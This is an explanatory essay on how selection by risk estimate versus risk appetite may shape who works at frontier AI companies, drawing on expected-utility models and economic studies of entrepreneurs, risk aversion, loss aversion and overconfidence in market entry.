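# Low Risk Estimates and High Risk Appetite: Two Ways Selection Shapes Who Builds Advanced AI

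## How a low risk estimate and a high risk appetite lead to the same choice

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models. Many people inside and outside these companies think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. The people who build it chose to apply, were hired and have so far chosen to stay, so there is no reason to expect them to think about danger as everyone else does. This sorting is called selection, and here it could work in two ways. In low-estimate selection, the people recruited or retained consider catastrophe less likely than those who stay out do. In risk-appetite selection, the people recruited or retained would accept a higher probability of catastrophe for what they hope to gain than those who stay out would.

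People who have held much the same kind of job building advanced AI have published risk estimates that differ by a factor of several thousand. Yann LeCun, formerly the chief AI scientist at Meta, has put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 0.01%. After a colleague resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, a senior researcher who remained there put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10% (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gives about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI. A simple model of the decision to join shows how people with such different estimates can make the same choice.

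### The joining rule

The model uses two numbers for each person. The risk estimate, p, is the probability the person gives to catastrophe if the project goes ahead. The acceptable limit, t, is the highest probability of catastrophe at which the person would still go ahead, given the gain they expect. The person joins when p is below t.

The limit t follows from expected utility, the standard economic account of choice under uncertainty. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is by a person's own lights, counting whatever that person cares about, and someone who maximises expected utility picks the option with the highest average, weighting each outcome by its probability. There are three outcomes here. The project can go well (U_good), it can end in catastrophe (U_bad), or the person can stay out and life goes on as before (U_stay). Joining is then worth

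p × U_bad + (1 − p) × U_good,

and it beats staying out when that sum exceeds U_stay. Solving for p gives the condition p < t, where

t = (U_good − U_stay) / (U_good − U_bad).

The numerator is how much success would improve on the present course, and the denominator is the distance between the worst outcome and the best. Utility, like temperature, can be measured on a scale with any zero and unit, so U_bad can be set at 0 and U_stay at 1 without changing the result. The formula then becomes t = 1 − 1/U_good. A person who thinks success would make the world 2% better than the present course (U_good = 1.02) has a limit of about 2%, and one who thinks it would be 25% better (U_good = 1.25) has a limit of 20%. To accept a 50% chance of catastrophe, a person would have to value the successful future at twice the present course.

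At a limit of 20%, the loss from catastrophe is four times as large as the gain from success, and at a limit of about 2%, it is fifty times as large.

People rarely do this arithmetic before accepting a job offer, and the model leaves things out. In particular, it treats staying out as safe, while most people who worry about AI expect some baseline risk, the probability of catastrophe if they themselves stay out. A high baseline risk can lead even a cautious person to join.

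### Ada and Ben

Imagine two engineers with offers from the same company. Ada's risk estimate is 1% and her acceptable limit is 2%, while Ben's are 15% and 20%. Both accept because their estimates are below their limits. If staying out is worth 1, joining is worth 0.99 × 1.02, or about 1.01, to Ada and 0.85 × 1.25, or about 1.06, to Ben. By this calculation, joining is worth more to Ben, although he thinks catastrophe is fifteen times as likely as Ada does.

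Swapping their numbers around shows who is missing from the company:

| | Limit of 2% | Limit of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| **Estimate of 1%** | joins (Ada) | joins |
| **Estimate of 15%** | stays out | joins (Ben) |

Only someone with Ben's estimate and Ada's limit stays away. Ada joined because she thinks the technology is less risky than that person does, and Ben joined because he accepts more risk. A company full of people like Ada would have been formed by low-estimate selection, and one full of people like Ben by risk-appetite selection. A real company presumably has some of each, along with people from the top right of the table, who would have joined for either reason alone.

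Under this rule, a high risk estimate from someone who goes on working is better evidence about their risk appetite than a low estimate is. When Ben tells a journalist that he puts the risk at 15%, the journalist learns that his limit is above 15%, provided that he is sincere and that baseline risk is not why he keeps working. When Ada says she puts it at 1%, the journalist learns only that her limit is above 1%. It could be 2% or 40%, so her estimate is hardly any evidence about her risk appetite.

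### Where a high limit comes from

In the formula, a limit like Ben's can have at least three sources, and only one of them is the taste for gambling that the term "risk appetite" suggests.

Risk aversion means preferring a sure outcome to a gamble with the same average payoff, and economists measure its strength with a coefficient. Ada and Ben might agree that catastrophe leaves a standard of living of 0, the present course is worth 1, and success is worth 1.56. A common assumption is that utility equals the standard of living raised to the power of one minus the coefficient. With a coefficient of 0, a person cares only about the average payoff, and the limit on acceptable risk is 36%. A coefficient of 0.5 gives Ben's limit of 20%, and one of about 0.955 gives Ada's 2%. The difference between their limits could therefore come entirely from how quickly extra prosperity loses its value for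 each of them.

This matters most where the promised gains are enormous. If utility has a ceiling, growth cannot raise U_good above it, so the limit on acceptable risk has a ceiling too. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) asked how much existential risk a benevolent planner would tolerate in return for faster growth. At a realistic level of risk aversion, their planner may prefer to forgo transformative AI entirely if the extinction risk cannot be reduced to zero. This conclusion reverses only if utility can rise without bound.

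A large personal gain can produce the same limit in a person who is not reckless. If Ada receives a founder's shares and lasting fame, her U_good may rise from 1.02 to 1.25 while her attitude to gambles stays the same. Pay has a stronger effect than one might expect, because she receives it whether or not the project ends well. If her salary is worth 0.1 to her in every future in which she joins, including those where she is paid only until a catastrophe, her U_good rises from 1.02 to 1.12, her U_bad becomes 0.1, and her limit rises from 2% to about 12%.

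The remaining source is giving little weight to harm that falls on others. Ben's 20% limit means that he counts the loss from catastrophe as four times the gain. If he has been counting mainly his own death, and he begins to count other people's deaths until the loss is fifty times the gain, his limit drops to Ada's 2%. But concern for others does not always lower the limit. Someone who cares about strangers will also count the diseases that AI might cure for them, and if the strangers' gains and losses are in the same proportion as his own, including them leaves his limit unchanged. Ignoring other people raises the limit only when they stand to lose more, relative to what they might gain, than the person deciding. This is a fair description of an executive whose company keeps much of the profit and shares the danger with the whole world, but it does not fit well for an idealist who takes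 an ordinary salary and hopes to end poverty, and whose limit may be just as high.

All three count as risk-appetite selection here, because the definition depends only on how high a person's limit is, not on why. The causes still need to be kept apart, because a pay cut would lower Ada's limit in the salary example but not the limit of someone who simply does not mind gambles.

### Why the choice alone cannot settle it

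An observer who knows only that Ada and Ben took the job can conclude that p is below t for each of them, but nothing more. Economists face this problem in many other settings, because they usually try to infer what people want from what they choose, and a choice made under uncertainty also depends on what people believe. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, argued that one cannot separate wants from beliefs using choices alone, and worked through a small example.

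In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, which experimenters took as evidence that people value fairness. Manski imagined six types of proposer, who care either about their own payoff alone or about both players' payoffs equally, and who hold one of three beliefs about how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer. He calculated the best offer for each type, and for four of the six it was exactly half. Two of those four were purely selfish but feared that the other player would refuse anything less. An even split therefore does not show that the proposer is fair. Similarly, an engineer who works at a frontier AI company is not necessarily reckless.

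Researchers usually deal with this problem by assuming that they know what people believe, most often that people's expectations are correct. Manski thought this assumption "implausible in the extreme" in many cases, and showed how it can mislead research on schooling. If young people ignore their own ability when they estimate what a degree would earn them, a researcher who assumes that they account for it may wrongly conclude that they don't care about earnings. The same mistake is easy to make with AI. A critic who puts the risk at 15%, and assumes that any well-informed person must do the same, will conclude that Ada is willing to run a 15% risk of killing everyone. That conclusion is wrong because Ada doesn't believe the critic's number. Manski asked how students could have correct expectations about the returns to schooling when experts disagreed about those returns, and experts disagree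 far more about AI risk.

In principle, observing more of a person's choices could separate their risk estimate from their risk appetite, which a single choice cannot do. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if a person's preferences among all possible acts satisfy certain conditions, exactly one set of probabilities, together with a utility scale that is unique apart from its zero and unit, accounts for them. In practice, an experimenter could offer Ada a choice between two bets with the same prize. She wins the first if a catastrophe happens and the second if someone draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. The experimenter varies the number of red balls until Ada no longer cares which bet she holds. If that happens at one red ball, her risk estimate is 1%. Savage's conditions do not require the estimate to be accurate, or even sensible, so Ada and Ben could both satisfy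 them and count as perfectly rational.

The method fails for catastrophes in particular, because it works only if the prize is worth the same to the person whatever happens. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) explains in detail what goes wrong otherwise. In one example, a political expert expects a candidate to win but considers his victory such a disaster that no payoff would matter to her afterwards. She will not bet on him, so anyone who infers her beliefs from her bets will think she expects him to lose. Another example goes back to a letter from the economist Robert Aumann to Savage. A man's wife faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her. He may value money quite differently if she dies, so his bets on the operation need not match what he thinks of her chances.

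Ben's case is an extreme form of the same difficulty. Suppose money after a catastrophe would be worth a tenth of what it is worth to him now. His bets would then weigh a tenth of his 15% chance of catastrophe against the full 85% chance of avoiding it, so he would bet like someone whose risk estimate is about 1.7%. Judged by his bets alone, he would seem only slightly more worried than Ada. If the catastrophe is extinction, the prize is worth nothing, and anyone who cares only about collecting it will bet as if the probability were zero. Baccelli concludes that identifying beliefs in such cases requires preferences that go beyond actual choices, such as answers about hypothetical situations.

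Manski's remedy was to ask people for their probabilities. Economists had long distrusted this approach because they held that one should believe what people do, not what they say. Manski looked for a scientific basis for that distrust and found little. When surveys began asking for probabilities in the 1990s, respondents were as willing to answer as they were with ordinary attitude questions, and they used the whole scale from 0 to 100. The economist Thomas Juster had already found in the 1960s that people's stated probabilities of buying something predicted their purchases better than yes-or-no answers did. Numbers are also less ambiguous than phrases such as "fairly likely", which different people interpret differently.

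Respondents typically round to the nearest 5%, except close to 0 and 100, where they round to the nearest 1%. Ben's estimate is only one rounding step from his limit, so rounding could hide the difference.

The acceptable limit also needs its own question, separate from the risk estimate, because people easily confuse the two. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who was working at OpenAI in 2023, gave both numbers in public. He had written that he might accept a risk of existential catastrophe of up to 0.02, a limit he called his "Faust parameter", in exchange for learning the answers to the deepest questions people have asked. Some readers took this limit for his risk estimate, and one well-known commentator asked him why he put the danger at "merely" 2%. Aaronson replied in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, where he did give an estimate. He put the chance that the race to build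 generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at around 2%, and said the chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity was similar or perhaps higher. He favoured going ahead, with extreme caution.

Taken literally, this puts Aaronson's p and t both at about 2%, right on the line between joining and staying out. But the comparison is not quite fair, because his Faust parameter is the risk he would accept for answers to great questions, while his reason for going ahead also includes the chance that AI rescues humanity from some other danger. The risk a person will accept depends on the gain, so a survey question about acceptable risk has to specify the gain.

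One person can sincerely give both a low and a high estimate of AI risk, depending on what the question counts as a catastrophe. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson explained, with some irony, that he got his 2% estimate by taking the geometric mean of 50%, which his most worried friends would consider sane, and 0.1%, which his other friends might. He added that the 2% covered only the classic scenario of a runaway machine, and that he gave a much higher probability to an existential catastrophe in which AI is one cause among several.

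### Applying, hiring and leaving

Selection can act when people decide whether to apply, when the organisation decides whom to hire, and when employees decide whether to stay. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider built a theory on these three steps in a 1987 address called "The People Make the Place". Jackson and Chung (2008) summarise the theory in *The People Make the Place Complicated*: organisations attract people who resemble their existing members, hire similar people, and lose those who do not fit, so their members grow more alike over time. Schneider (2020) later applied the idea to whole occupations in *People Management in Work Organizations*, arguing that accounting firms differ from advertising agencies because different kinds of people enter the two fields.

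At a frontier AI company, most of the sorting could happen before anyone applies. The person with an estimate of 15% and a limit of 2% never sends an application, so there is no record of their reasons. Hiring could then unintentionally add to the effect. An interviewer cannot see p or t, but may favor candidates who are excited about the work, as both Ada and Ben may well be.

Attrition is a form of selection when the people who leave differ from those who stay. Bad news sometimes, but not always, drives out the cautious and leaves people like Ben in charge. Suppose researchers discover a new way for the project to end in disaster, with a probability of 3%, in addition to the risks people already feared. Ada's estimate rises to about 4%, twice her limit, and she resigns. Ben's rises to just under 18%, and he stays.

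Suppose instead that the news is general evidence that AI systems are harder to control than people thought, and that it multiplies everyone's odds of catastrophe by 1.5. Ada's estimate rises from 1% to about 1.5%, which is still below her limit. Ben's rises from 15% to about 21%, which is above his, so he has to leave. The same company would lose people like Ada after one kind of discovery and people like Ben after another, so a wave of resignations does not by itself show which kind of people remain.

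There is decent evidence that this sorting happens for personality, but weaker evidence for each separate step. Schneider, Smith and colleagues, in *Personality and organizations*, examined about 13,000 managers in 142 American organisations and found that managers within an organisation were relatively alike in personality. The theory predicts this likeness, but the finding cannot show whether it arose from who applied, who was hired or who left. The experiment in *Do People Make the Place?* tested the first step by giving people job offers from two organisations. People who chose different organisations differed in their need for achievement but in none of the other needs measured, which the study describes as only weak support.

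Billsberry (2004), in *ASA Theory*, tested the same step on 621 real applicants to nine British utility companies. Their values were somewhat related to where they applied, but every significant effect of the company disappeared once Billsberry controlled for the type of work they were looking for. The applicants had sorted themselves by occupation rather than by employer. The studies of departure that Billsberry reviews had mixed results. In 93 top management teams at American banks and financial companies, the executives who differed most from their colleagues were the most likely to leave, but a study of 344 managers in four British organisations found no sign of sorting by departure.

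If AI resembles the utilities, the large differences in how much risk people estimate and accept would be between those who go into frontier AI and those with similar skills who do something else. Comparing OpenAI's staff with Anthropic's would miss most of these differences. But the resemblance may be weak, because some AI companies come close to telling applicants that their product might end civilisation. Gas companies don't, so applicants to those AI companies have more reason to choose between employers based on risk. None of these studies measured how likely people thought a catastrophe was or how much risk they would accept.

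A company's average risk estimate can also be low without any selection, if people change their minds after they join. Billsberry describes an old study of an American women's college with a strong liberal tradition, where many students from conservative families adopted liberal attitudes to win their classmates' acceptance. Someone who surveyed only the final-year students could easily have concluded that the college had selected liberal applicants. Similarly, an engineer who joins with an estimate of 15% and lowers it to 1% after three years among optimistic colleagues would look exactly like Ada in a survey of current staff. To tell them apart, we would need an estimate recorded before the engineer joined.

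## Who starts a firm: risk aversion and the choice of occupation

Economists have studied selection by risk appetite for about a century, mostly by asking why some people start firms and others work for them. Founders give up a fairly safe wage for a profit that may never come, so they ought to be people who accept a high chance of failure. The American economist Frank Knight gave the question its modern form in 1921. Gabszewicz and Laussel (2003), in *Increasing Returns, Entrepreneurship and Imperfect Competition*, trace three explanations to him: people are more likely to become entrepreneurs if they are less risk-averse, more able, or wealthier.

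Knight also separated risk, where the odds are known, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where they are not. Business owners usually face uncertainty, because business situations are, as Knight put it, "far too unique" for statistics to be any guide. Holm, Opper and Nee (2013) point out in *Entrepreneurs Under Uncertainty* that Knight thought entrepreneurs might be better than other people at judging uncertainty, but did not claim that they mind it less. In Knight's account, founders could therefore differ from employees in beliefs as well as in risk appetite, but the best-known model of founders' risk aversion leaves out differences in belief.

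### A town of founders and employees

In *A General Equilibrium Entrepreneurial Theory of Firm Formation Based on Risk Aversion*, Kihlstrom and Laffont (1979) imagined an economy in which everyone has the same savings, can use the same technology and is equally good at running a firm. People differ only in how risk-averse they are. Everyone knows the odds of a good or bad year, which are the same for every firm. Each person either takes a job at the market wage or hires workers at that wage and keeps what is left of the firm's output after paying them.

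Feng and Rauch (2015), in *The Impact of Entrepreneurial Risk Aversion on Wages in General Equilibrium*, break the model into three steps. In the first, a would-be founder works out how many people to hire. Each extra worker raises the profit in a good year and the loss in a bad one, so more risk-averse founders hire fewer. Founders can't hire more workers than their savings could pay if the firm produced nothing, so employees always receive their wages.

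Each person then compares running that firm with taking a job. Everyone has a break-even wage at which the two are equally attractive, and it is lower for people who are more risk-averse. The market wage adjusts until the number of jobs equals the number of people who want one. The person whose break-even wage equals the market wage is the cut-off. Everyone less risk-averse starts a firm, and everyone more risk-averse works for one.

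An example town has 600 residents, each with savings of 1,000. A worker produces 300 in a good year and nothing in a bad year, and the two are equally likely. The coefficient of risk aversion is 0.5 for 100 residents and 1 (logarithmic utility) for the other 500.

At a wage of 100, each worker earns the founder 200 in a good year and costs her 100 in a bad one. If her coefficient of risk aversion is *a*, she does best to hire until her wealth after a bad year would be (100/200)^(1/*a*) of her wealth after a good one. That fraction is a quarter when the coefficient is 0.5, so she hires five people and ends up with either 2,000 or 500. She values this gamble as much as a certain 1,125. A job would leave her with 1,100, so she founds the firm.

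Someone with a risk aversion coefficient of 1 would stop at a fraction of one half, after hiring only two or three people, and would value the result at about 1,061, so he takes a job instead. The 100 founders offer 500 jobs and 500 people want them, so the wage stays at 100.

### Firm size, efficiency and wages

The least risk-averse founders run the largest firms. A resident with a coefficient of 0.25 would hire about eight people at the same wage. These differences in firm size are inefficient if each extra worker adds less to a firm's output than the one before, because the town could produce more by moving workers from large firms to small ones. According to Gabszewicz and Laussel, Kihlstrom and Laffont also found that founders carry all the risk when it would be better for everyone to carry a little, and that too many people start firms.

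Even so, the founders, who mind risk least, protect their neighbours by taking it on for them. In a bad year, a founder in the town loses half her savings, while her five employees still receive their full wages.

Kihlstrom and Laffont also argued that wages fall if everyone becomes more risk-averse. But they assumed in their proof that all entrepreneurs were identical, which requires the whole population to be identical and so leaves out the sorting their model was meant to explain. Feng and Rauch proved the result without this assumption. At the old wage, greater risk aversion makes some people near the cut-off look for jobs instead of founding firms, while the remaining founders hire fewer workers. Job-seekers then outnumber jobs, so the wage has to fall.

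Suppose the town's risk-aversion coefficients rise from 0.5 to 0.6 and from 1 to 1.2. At a wage of 100, each founder now wants only about 4.2 workers, so there are 420 jobs for 500 people. The wage falls to about 93, and each founder hires five workers again. The same 100 people still run the firms because, although they are more cautious than before, they remain the least cautious people in town, and lower wages have made founding more attractive.

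Founders in this model can therefore be cautious people, as long as they are less cautious than those who don't start firms. A general rise in caution does not by itself stop everyone from starting firms.

### The same choice with different odds

Everyone in the town agrees about the odds, so anyone who founds a firm must be less risk-averse than anyone who doesn't. This no longer holds once people can disagree about the odds. For example, a person with a salary of 100 could instead start a firm that will pay either 60 or 180. The value of the firm to that person is the certain income they would consider just as good as starting it.

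If success and failure are equally likely, a risk-neutral person, whose coefficient is 0, values the firm at its average payoff of 120. With logarithmic utility, which is a coefficient of 1, the firm is worth the square root of 60 × 180, or about 104. With a coefficient of 2, utility is minus one divided by income, and the firm is worth only 90. Of the three, only the person with a coefficient of 2 keeps the salary. Anyone with a coefficient above about 1.26 would do the same.

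| Coefficient of risk aversion | Value if success is 50% likely | Value if success is 65% likely | Highest acceptable chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 138 | 67% |
| 1 | 104 | 123 | 54% |
| 2 | 90 | 106 | 40% |

If the person with a coefficient of 2 comes to believe that success is 65% likely, the firm is worth about 106 to them, and they give up the salary too. Their attitude to risk has not changed. They would still accept up to a 40% chance of failure, and they now believe the chance is 35%. An economist who assumed this person knew the odds were even would wrongly conclude that their coefficient was below 1.26, much as the critic misjudged Ada.

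### How much risk attitudes differ between occupations

Ordinary employees do sort into occupations by their willingness to take risks, but only very weakly. In *Cross-sectional Earnings Risk and Occupational Sorting* (2006), Bonin, Dohmen and colleagues used a large German household survey that in 2004 asked people to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. Their main sample was men aged 25 to 55 in full-time jobs, excluding the self-employed. They measured how risky an occupation's pay was by predicting each man's earnings from his schooling, experience and other characteristics, then calculating how widely actual earnings in the occupation scattered around the predictions. A wider scatter makes it harder for a newcomer to know what he will earn.

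Across 28 occupations, the average willingness to take risks accounted for about a fifth of the variation in this earnings risk. Among 4,094 individual men, the relationship was statistically significant but tiny, and willingness alone explained 0.4% of the variation. Each extra point of willingness went with an increase of about 0.001 in earnings risk, which ranged from roughly 0.2 to 0.8. An extra year of education went with a difference about four times as large. So an occupation's average willingness can be related to its earnings risk even though you can tell almost nothing about one man's willingness from his job.

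Riskier occupations also paid better, so some men may have entered them for the money, as Ada might for a founder's shares. When Bonin and colleagues held earnings constant, the relationship between risk attitudes and occupational risk weakened but did not disappear.

One would expect a larger difference between employees and founders. In *Low risk aversion encourages the choice for entrepreneurship* (2002), Cramer, Hartog and colleagues compared 330 Dutch people who had been self-employed at some point with 1,567 who never had. They measured risk aversion with a question about a hypothetical risk. More risk-averse people were less likely to have been self-employed, but the researchers did not trust their measure enough to conclude that risk attitudes had caused the choice.

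The apparent size of the difference depends on how one measures it. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Entrepreneurship*, Koudstaal, Sloof and van Praag (2016) put the same questions to 910 entrepreneurs, 397 managers and 981 other employees in the Netherlands. Managers are a useful comparison because they resemble entrepreneurs in age, education and the kind of decisions they make, but mostly do not bear the losses themselves.

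Participants first chose between gambles for real money and later rated their own willingness to take risks. The measure of risk aversion was ten choices between an even chance of €300 or nothing and a certain sum, which rose from €25 to €250. The more often someone took the certain sum, the more risk-averse they were. In a similar list, participants could accept or refuse an even chance of winning €6 or losing an amount between €1 and €10. In a third, they chose between an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls and one with an unknown mixture that paid a different prize.

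| Average result | Entrepreneurs | Managers | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated willingness to take risks (0–10) | 6.90 | 6.31 | 5.80 |
| Safe choices when nothing could be lost (of 10) | 5.03 | 5.17 | 5.78 |
| Safe choices when money could be lost (of 10) | 4.77 | 5.08 | 5.29 |
| Choices of the urn with known odds (of 10) | 5.88 | 5.90 | 5.54 |

Entrepreneurs rated themselves as clearly more willing to take risks than managers or employees did. The gap between entrepreneurs and employees was fairly large, at about 0.6 standard deviations. In the gambles for €300 or nothing, that gap was less than half as large, and entrepreneurs did not differ significantly from managers. Employees seemed slightly more comfortable than the others with unknown odds, but this difference disappeared once Koudstaal and colleagues compared people of similar age, sex, education, experience and income.

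The self-ratings and the gambles measured rather different things, with a correlation of only 0.17. People who called themselves willing to take risks tended to be less bothered by losses and unknown odds, and less risk-averse in the economist's sense. Some entrepreneurs may also have been describing the kind of person they thought an entrepreneur should be. The researchers had said in the invitation that the study would compare occupations, but the gap remained when they left this out of a later experiment.

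The gambles imply risk-aversion coefficients of about 0 to 0.21 for the average entrepreneur or manager and 0.21 to 0.37 for the average employee. These differences are too small to lead people to different choices in the salary example. Even someone with a coefficient of 0.37 would value the firm that pays 60 or 180 at about 114, well above the salary of 100. That person would accept up to a 62% chance of failure, compared with 67% for someone who is risk-neutral, so a disagreement of five percentage points about the chance of failure would matter as much as the whole difference in risk aversion. People may be more cautious with a year's income than with €300, so the true difference could be larger.

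It could also be larger among founders of more ambitious companies. Of the entrepreneurs in the study, 43% had at most one employee. The 446 who had incorporated their business were significantly less risk-averse in the gambles than both managers and employees. This result fits Kihlstrom and Laffont's model better than the overall averages do. An AI company is also more like an incorporated firm than a sole trader.

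Risk aversion could also have opposing effects on whether people start a firm. *Risk, Balanced Skills and Entrepreneurship* (2016) proposes that cautious people acquire a broader mix of skills, which makes them more likely to become entrepreneurs. If so, simply comparing founders with employees underestimates how strongly risk aversion discourages people from founding a firm, because some founders are cautious people who had acquired those skills.

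### Losses and rivals

Loss aversion distinguished entrepreneurs from managers better than risk aversion did. Loss-averse people mind a loss more than they enjoy a gain of the same size. They may happily choose between two uncertain prizes but refuse a bet that could leave them worse off than they started.

Participants in the original experiment could lose at most €10, which is too little to matter much to a chief executive. Koudstaal and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in December 2014 with 697 entrepreneurs, 265 managers and 969 employees, most of whom had not taken part in the first. The new bet offered an even chance of winning €300 or losing up to €350. Out of eight choices, entrepreneurs refused the bet 2.68 times on average, managers 3.51 times and employees 3.70 times.

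Entrepreneurs and managers differed only when they had to weigh a possible gain against a possible loss. They did not differ when they chose between gambles with only gains or between gambles with only losses. If entrepreneurs had a different attitude to risk in general, or treated probabilities differently, the difference should have appeared in those choices too.

A further test involved a decision with no element of chance. The researchers offered half the participants a bread tray to buy and gave the other half the same tray to sell. People usually ask more for something they own than they would pay for it, which economists attribute to loss aversion. The average selling price was 1.65 times the average buying price among entrepreneurs, 1.86 times among managers and 2.00 times among employees.

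The difference is well supported but small. The researchers estimate from the gambles that a loss weighs 1.71 times as much as an equal gain for the median entrepreneur and 1.87 times as much for the median manager. If both regard the salary of 100 as their starting point, the firm offers a gain of 80 or a loss of 40. The entrepreneur would then accept up to a 54% chance of failure, and the manager up to 52%. Slightly different beliefs about the odds could again easily outweigh the difference in attitude.

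Willingness to compete and to trust also sets founders apart. Holm and colleagues drew a random sample of 700 chief executives from business registers in China's Yangzi delta and compared them with 200 other people from the same region. The executives had run their companies for at least three years and had at least ten employees. In gambles for money, with known or unknown odds, they behaved much like the others. But they were more willing to enter a competition and to let a stranger, instead of a random device, decide how to divide a sum of money.

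These two choices depend on beliefs about other people. Someone may enter a competition because they enjoy competing or because they expect to win, and may rely on a stranger because they expect the stranger to be generous. The ordinary gambles make it unlikely that a general taste for risk explains the result, but they cannot distinguish enjoyment from expectation. Optimism is plausibly part of the explanation. Koudstaal, Sloof and van Praag compared the same three occupations again in *Are Entrepreneurs more Optimistic and Overconfident than Managers and Employees?* and found that entrepreneurs were more optimistic by disposition than managers or employees.

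The Chinese and Dutch results only partly agree. The Dutch entrepreneurs were less risk-averse than ordinary employees, while the Chinese executives did not differ from the general population. But neither study found that, when the odds were known and nothing could be lost, entrepreneurs in general took more risk than every comparison group.

### Attitudes before and after founding a firm

All these studies of founders measured attitudes after people had chosen their occupation, so they cannot show that the attitudes came first. Running a firm might teach someone to tolerate losses. Managers might become more afraid of losses because employers blame them for failures more than they reward them for successes. Koudstaal and colleagues say their experiments cannot rule out either possibility, and cite a 2014 study by Brachert and Hyll that casts doubt on the idea that risk attitudes stay the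 same when people become entrepreneurs. Holm and colleagues likewise cannot say whether their executives had always been different or had become so through experience.

A cautious man in a risky job might gradually come to see himself as a risk-taker, because acting against one's own attitudes is uncomfortable. If this explained the link between risk attitudes and occupations, the link should be strongest among men who had worked longest. In the German data, which allow a rough test, Bonin and colleagues found a significant link only among the middle half of men by work experience, not among the most or least experienced quarters.

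Bonin and colleagues concluded that people need some years to discover their talents and find a suitable occupation. That would explain why the link is absent among newcomers, but not why it disappears again later. The result is evidence against a steady effect of work on attitudes, and against the idea that people sort themselves completely when they first choose a career. Retention and job changes remain possible explanations.

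At an AI company, then, people's limits on acceptable risk could shift after they are hired, just as their risk estimates could. For example, Ada might join with a limit of 2% and raise it to 20% after years of working with people like Ben.

### From a failed firm to a catastrophe

A founder bears most of the loss if her firm fails. In Kihlstrom and Laffont's town, whoever accepts the gamble also bears the loss, which is why Bonin and colleagues can say that sorting by risk attitude improves how a market allocates risk. If Ben helps to build a system with a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, most of the loss would fall on people who never accepted the gamble, including those who share Ada's limit of 2%. He is not relieving them of risk, as a founder does for her employees, and they receive no wage for bearing it.

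The loss is also survivable. Someone whose restaurant fails can look for a job, and after enough restaurants have closed, others have some idea of how often it happens. After an extinction, nobody would be left to correct their estimate of the risk. The coefficients that describe choices between two incomes may also be a poor guide when one possible outcome is extinction.

Caution about one's own money also does not imply caution about a catastrophe. Most people who build frontier AI receive a salary, so they would count as cautious in the model of the town. An engineer could refuse to risk €350 on an even bet and still accept a 20% chance of catastrophe because she thinks AI might cure most diseases.

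## The market-entry experiment: overconfidence separated from risk-taking

A founder may know that most new firms fail and accept those odds, or she may believe that her own odds are better. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), the economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo separated these two reasons for entering a market with a laboratory experiment. The same people repeatedly decided whether to enter a market, where success depended on skill in some rounds and on luck in others.

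### The rules of the game

Between 12 and 16 people played in each of eight sessions. At the start of each round, the experimenters announced a market capacity of 2, 4, 6 or 8. Each player then decided whether to enter without knowing what the others would do. Players who stayed out kept a stake of $10, while entrants' payoffs depended on their rank. With a capacity of 4, for example, the top four entrants won $20, $15, $10 and $5, and every other entrant lost $10. The prizes totaled $50 at every capacity.

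The industry profit, which is the total that all entrants gain or lose, equals $50 minus $10 for each entrant beyond the market's capacity. With a capacity of 4, seven entrants make $20 in total, nine break even, and ten lose $10. If everyone cared only about the average payoff and judged it correctly, entry would stop at about five entrants above capacity.

Each session had 24 rounds. In 12 of them, the ranks were random. In the other 12, the ranks depended on a test, which consisted of puzzles in the first two sessions and a quiz about sports and current events in the rest. Players knew which kind of round they were in but did not learn their ranks until the end, so they could not learn from losing.

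Camerer and Lovallo also varied how they recruited people. For half the sessions, they used an ordinary invitation to earn money. For the other half, they explained in the invitation that payoffs would depend on knowledge of sports and current events, and added, "If you are very good you might earn a considerable sum of money."

### The chance rounds as a control for risk appetite

Suppose the capacity is 4 and a player expects ten people to enter, including herself. If chance sets the ranks, six of the ten will lose, so her risk of losing is 60%. The average winner gains $12.50 and each loser loses $10, so a player who cares only about the average payoff will accept a risk of up to about 56%, and she stays out because hers is higher.

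Now suppose that skill sets the ranks, and that she again expects ten entrants but decides to enter. The prizes and her attitude to gambles are the same, so her estimate of her own chance of losing must have fallen below 56%, which means she expects to outrank many of the others. Someone who loves gambling and would accept a 70% risk enters in both kinds of round, and so adds nothing to the difference in entry between them. The chance rounds show how much risk each player will accept, so any extra entry in the skill rounds points to a lower risk estimate.

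She might also enter a skill round because she thinks the quiz will deter other players. To check this, Camerer and Lovallo had players forecast the number of entrants in every round and paid them for correct forecasts. The design does not rule out a third possibility, that some people enjoy a contest of skill more than a lottery.

### Entry and profits

Danková and Servátka (2019), in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, repeated the experiment in New Zealand and compared their results with the original ones.

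| Average industry profit per round | Chance rounds | Skill rounds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ordinary invitation | $19.79 | $10.83 | $8.96 |
| Original, invitation mentioning skill | $13.96 | −$13.13 | $27.09 |
| Repeat, ordinary invitation | $25.21 | $23.75 | $1.46 |
| Repeat, invitation mentioning skill | $33.33 | $28.54 | $4.79 |

In the original experiment, profits were lower when skill mattered, because more people entered. Each losing entrant costs the group $10, so the drop in profits amounts to about one extra loser per skill round in groups recruited with the ordinary invitation, and nearly three in groups whose invitation mentioned skill. In the chance rounds, the same players earned less than they could have because they entered too rarely. They were, if anything, a little cautious about gambles, but too many of them still entered when the payoff depended on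 their own skill.

Camerer and Lovallo concluded from the forecasts that the main cause was overconfidence. Players foresaw that many others would enter but thought they would do better than most of them.

The large losses among people who had volunteered for a quiz are the result most relevant to who joins an AI company. A sports fan who answers such an invitation may well know more about sports than most students, but he will compete against others who answered it, and most of them are sports fans too. Camerer and Lovallo called the failure to account for this "reference group neglect".

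### The repeat in New Zealand, and hard tasks

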